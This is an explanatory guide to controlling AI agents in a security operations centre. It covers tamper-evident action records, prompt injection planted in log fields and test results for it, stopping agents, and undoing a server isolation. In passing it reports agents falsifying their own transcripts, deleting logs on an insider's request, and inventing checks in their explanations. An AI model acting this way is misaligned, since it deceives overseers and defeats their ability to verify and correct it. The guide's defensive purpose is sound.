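| Evidence read | The 12 log records that the agent retrieved, with a hash of each |
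| Tool call | Isolate the accounts file server for 30 minutes |
| Policy applied | Shared servers need an analyst's approval, with the policy's version |
| Approver | The analyst on duty, at 14:00 |
| State before | A saved copy of the firewall rules and a list of running services |
| State after | Isolation rule active from 14:02, confirmed by a connection test |
| Undo step | Remove the isolation rule, then test access from an accounts computer |

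The list of evidence an agent read becomes important when some of that evidence turns out to be false. If someone discovers that a note in the case history is wrong, the SOC can search the records for every action that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that most systems don't allow this. After an agent acts on a poisoned record, there is usually no defined set of decisions to repair. The survey calls rollback (returning to an earlier state) the rarest capability in such systems.

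The action number also helps people outside the SOC. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone affected by an action be able to challenge it without access to the agent's control panel. An employee whose account the agent disabled by mistake could give the number to the IT desk, which could find the record and call the responsible analyst.

A separate program should record what the agent does, and the agent should have no way to change that record. In another Five Eyes scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Logs need this protection even without a malicious insider, since some agents in the Hugging Face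 case falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The recording program can make tampering easier to detect by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If somebody changed or removed an entry, the hashes would no longer match. An intruder who controlled the program could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to a system with different administrators.

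The policy program should write the first part of each entry before it lets the action proceed, and block the action if the write fails. But an intruder who disabled the recording program would then also stop the agent from isolating machines, so analysts need a separate way to isolate them, such as a direct login to the firewall.

An agent's explanation of what it did can suggest what to check, but it is not evidence that the action happened. A language model generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so they can be false. An explanation can include a check of the leave calendar that the agent never made, or describe an isolation as successful when the firewall rejected the command. The Five Eyes guidance recommends using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. For the file server, the firewall's log can show whether the rule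 took effect, and a failed connection from an office computer can confirm that the rule works.

These records contain personal data and sometimes passwords, so few people should have access to them. They also grow quickly, and according to the guidance, logs of agents' reasoning are often so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to extract. Keeping the short structured record for every action and linking it to the full transcript would let an analyst review a night's work without reading everything the agents wrote.

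### When the evidence contains instructions

Prompt injection can reach an investigating agent through many kinds of record. The log of a failed sign-in may store whatever somebody typed as a user name, and a file name or an email's subject line can hold a whole sentence. The software gives this text to the model along with the SOC's instructions, and the model has no fully reliable way to separate the two. An attacker could therefore plant text describing an attack as an approved test, which may lead the agent to dismiss the alert, or blame an innocent employee, whose account the agent may then disable.

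*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested such text in industrial documents, where it succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Average success ranged from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for quality-control inspection, but the attack's purpose made a bigger difference than the task. Attempts to falsify the result succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 61% to 71% for attempts to break the required output format. This is a problem for a SOC because a program can easily reject a report in the wrong format, but not a correctly formatted report with a false account name.

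These were not security logs, and a SOC agent can often compare one record with another. But planted text still influenced some agents' actions in OpenSec, which did use security logs.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) has a test design that a SOC could adapt to its own agent. The test plants text in one field of a synthetic log of an attack, then checks whether GPT-4o-mini calls the activity harmless, advises against escalating it, or leaves the attack out of a summary. It compares four defence settings, using 120 malicious logs in each condition. Even if planted text never succeeded in 120 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 3%. The test leaves harmless logs unaltered, so it can't measure how often planted text would make an agent accuse somebody innocent. A SOC whose agent can disable accounts should add harmless logs with planted text.

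Filters that look for planted instructions help, but a patient intruder can keep trying. If a filter caught 95% of planted texts and an intruder tried 100 unrelated ones, the chance of at least one getting through would be over 99%. But the filter would catch about 95 of them, and instructions to an AI agent in a user-name field are good evidence of an attack. The SOC should therefore raise an alert each time the filter catches a planted text, as well as removing the text.

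The damage is easier to limit if the agent that reads suspicious text can't act on it. The Five Eyes guidance recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. At the clerk's company, one agent could read emails and logs but have no containment tools. It would send the policy program a finding with fixed fields, such as the account, the machine and the number of the supporting record. The program would fetch the original record and require a second one that the intruder could not have written, perhaps from the firewall. Planted text could still mislead the reading agent, but it could not get a machine isolated without a genuine record to support the finding. Some real attacks will leave only one record, and an analyst would have to review those.

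This arrangement does little against written instructions to dismiss an alert, because the agent needs no containment tools to dismiss one. The SOC could apply the same rule by refusing to close an alert based on text that an outsider could have written. For example, before closing an alert as an approved test, it could check that the test appears in the company's own calendar.

The guidance also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy. Planted text could mislead both agents if they both read it, especially if they run on the same model. The second agent should therefore see only the proposed action and the structured finding.

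### Stopping an agent

The NCSC says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. As with stopping a simulation, closing the agent's program may not be enough. According to Turner, the NCSC therefore also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. In a SOC, staff also have to cancel actions waiting in other systems. If the agent has just asked the company's management software to isolate five laptops, the software may still isolate them after the agent is stopped.

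Revoking the agent's credentials should stop it from making new requests, but only if the systems it uses check for revocation. Otherwise, a ten-minute credential could keep working for up to ten minutes after the order to stop.

Stopping the agent should not automatically undo its earlier actions. If it did, an intruder who triggered the stop would get back every account and machine the agent had contained. The company must also be able to reverse a mistaken isolation while the agent is off, so another program should hold the saved settings and run any timers.

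The Five Eyes guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is sometimes better than stopping the agent completely. For example, if the agent twice asked to disable an administrator's account, the policy program could take away its containment tools but let it keep reading logs, so the SOC could still use it to investigate an ongoing incident.

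Somebody still has to notice the problem and feel able to act. In its blog post on the Five Eyes guidance, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC advises naming who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. It says these people should have both the power and the incentive to intervene. An analyst who expects blame for stopping an agent needlessly will probably wait too long. It would help to let anyone on duty stop the agent, and require a manager's approval only to restart it.

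After the incidents of July and August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough. The interim advice suggests running agents in office hours first, when more people are watching, and extending their work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible, but it delays the agent's help at the times a SOC is most likely to need it. Until the controls have proved effective, the agent could investigate at night and wake an analyst before taking any action.

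### Isolating and restoring a server

The request to isolate the accounts file server turns out to be based on a false alarm, so staff have to reverse the isolation. The whole sequence might look like this.

| Time | Step | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The analyst approves a 30-minute isolation | The server's name and address match the inventory |
| 14:01 | A control program saves the firewall rules, network settings, running services and open connections | The saved copy is complete and opens on another machine |
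| 14:02 | The program adds an isolation rule and starts the timer | An office computer can't reach the server, but the management connection works |
| 14:12 | The program checks the server's health | The file service is running and new log records are still arriving |
| 14:20 | The analyst learns that a new backup program was copying the files | The IT desk confirms that it installed the program that morning |
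| 14:22 | The control program removes the isolation rule and cancels the timer | The current settings match the saved ones, apart from changes that staff can explain |
| 14:25 | A member of the accounts department tests the server | The person can open, edit and save a shared file |

Saving the settings first follows a principle from *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents. Before any destructive action, the design requires the system to record enough information to reverse it. Databases have long done this so that they can undo a faulty change. The saved copy can't be only on the server, because the program has to be able to reach it while the server is isolated.

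The isolation rule has to leave the management connection and the connection that carries the server's logs open. Without the management connection, the program could not remove its own rule remotely. A defending agent in one of the range tests described earlier made a similar mistake and locked itself out of its own computer.

At 14:22, the program removes the one rule it added instead of replacing all the settings with the saved copy. If an administrator had blocked another dangerous address at 14:10, restoring the saved copy would have unblocked it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found in experiments with files, databases and other software that recovery depended partly on what had changed since the system saved its earlier state. Cancelling the timer also matters, because a forgotten timer could alter the settings again at 14:32.

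The timer mainly protects the accounts department if the analyst gets distracted or the agent stops working. But it would also reconnect the server during a real attack if nobody intervened, and an intruder could wait for that to happen. The program should therefore call the analyst ten minutes before the timer runs out, and a second person if the analyst doesn't answer.

If nobody answers, the server should reconnect automatically only when the evidence of an attack is weak. Suppose that another hour of needless isolation would cost $4,000 and reconnecting a compromised server would cost $50,000. By the formula used earlier for laptops, the server should stay isolated if the chance of an attack is above 4,000 ÷ 54,000, or about 7%. When the evidence is stronger, the program could let staff back in but keep the server's internet access blocked and the suspect account disabled.

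### Consequences that remain

At 14:25 the server has its old settings back, and a log of commands would show a successful reversal. But the department may still have several problems, and a real attack would have left more. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends judging an undo by its consequences, not by whether the command succeeded.

| Consequence | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| A payment file due to leave at 14:10 did not go | Send it again, after checking that the bank did not receive the first attempt |
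| The bank's deadline passed at 14:15 | Apologise and pay any late fee, because the payment can't arrive on time |
| An employee lost unsaved work | Type it again, unless the program kept a copy |
| In a real attack, traces of the intruder's live connection disappeared from memory | None, unless somebody copied the memory first |
| In a real attack, the intruder copied files before 14:02 | Replace any passwords in the files and warn the people affected, since nobody can recall the data |

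Copying a server's memory as evidence takes time, and the intruder can keep taking files while the copy runs. A team could decide in advance to isolate servers with sensitive data first, then copy their memory immediately without restarting them. It would lose some details of live connections but probably keep much of the other evidence in memory.

A tool's label is not a safe guide to whether staff can undo what the tool does. Waghmare and Sufi rated the reversibility of 536 tools on a five-level scale. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, about one in four, the tool's own label implied a different rating from their draft one. Their ratings may be wrong too. A reviewer working with an AI's help approved 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched the draft. Waghmare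 and Sufi acknowledge that they have not shown that the whole list is accurate or that it reduces harm in practice.

Unlike a single label per tool, the scale takes account of the details of each call, such as its target. The company should rehearse undoing the action on each kind of machine and keep its own list of what stays broken. If nobody can repair something on that list, a person must approve the action before the agent takes it.

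### Acceptance tests

The word "immediately" in the NCSC's advice is too vague to test against, so the company has to set a time limit, such as 60 seconds from the order to stop. The time should be measured up to the last change that any system makes at the agent's request. If the agent's program closes after two seconds but the management software isolates one more laptop 38 seconds later, the time to stop is 40 seconds.

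The team should run the test while the agent is busy, with several actions waiting, and report the slowest stopping time as well as the average. Even if the agent stops in time in all 20 drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%. Some drills should begin with an unannounced staged fault, because stopping the agent in 40 seconds helps little if nobody notices the problem for three hours.

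The team can measure the share of actions successfully undone by trying to reverse a set of them in a cyber range. Suppose it tries to reverse 50 actions and restores the right settings in 48 cases, but staff can work normally within the time limit in only 45. The score should be 45 out of 50, or 90%, which is compatible with a true rate of 78% to 97%. The team should report separate scores for accounts, laptops and servers, since many easy account reversals could hide a poor result on servers. It should count actions it can't undo as failures in the overall score, because otherwise it could raise the score by relabelling difficult actions as irreversible.

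The company has to check the action record for completeness against logs the agent did not write. If the firewall, sign-in service and management software logged 200 changes under the agent's identity, and the action record has full entries for 194 of them, the record is 97% complete. This comparison works only if the agent has its own identity. The other six changes need investigation. The policy program should have created an entry before each change, so a missing entry suggests that the agent found a way around it. The company should therefore require 100% completeness for containment actions. It should also look for entries with no matching change, which may mean that a command failed and nobody noticed.

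A new model, tool or set of instructions can change all these results, so the team should repeat the tests after every update and be ready to restore the previous version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises treating this as a recovery procedure and testing it too. The old instructions alone may not work with newer tools or a changed memory, so the team should also save the tool versions, the configuration and a copy of the agent's memory. Restoring an old memory removes what the agent has learned since, including analysts' corrections from real cases, so staff will have to add those corrections again before using the agent.
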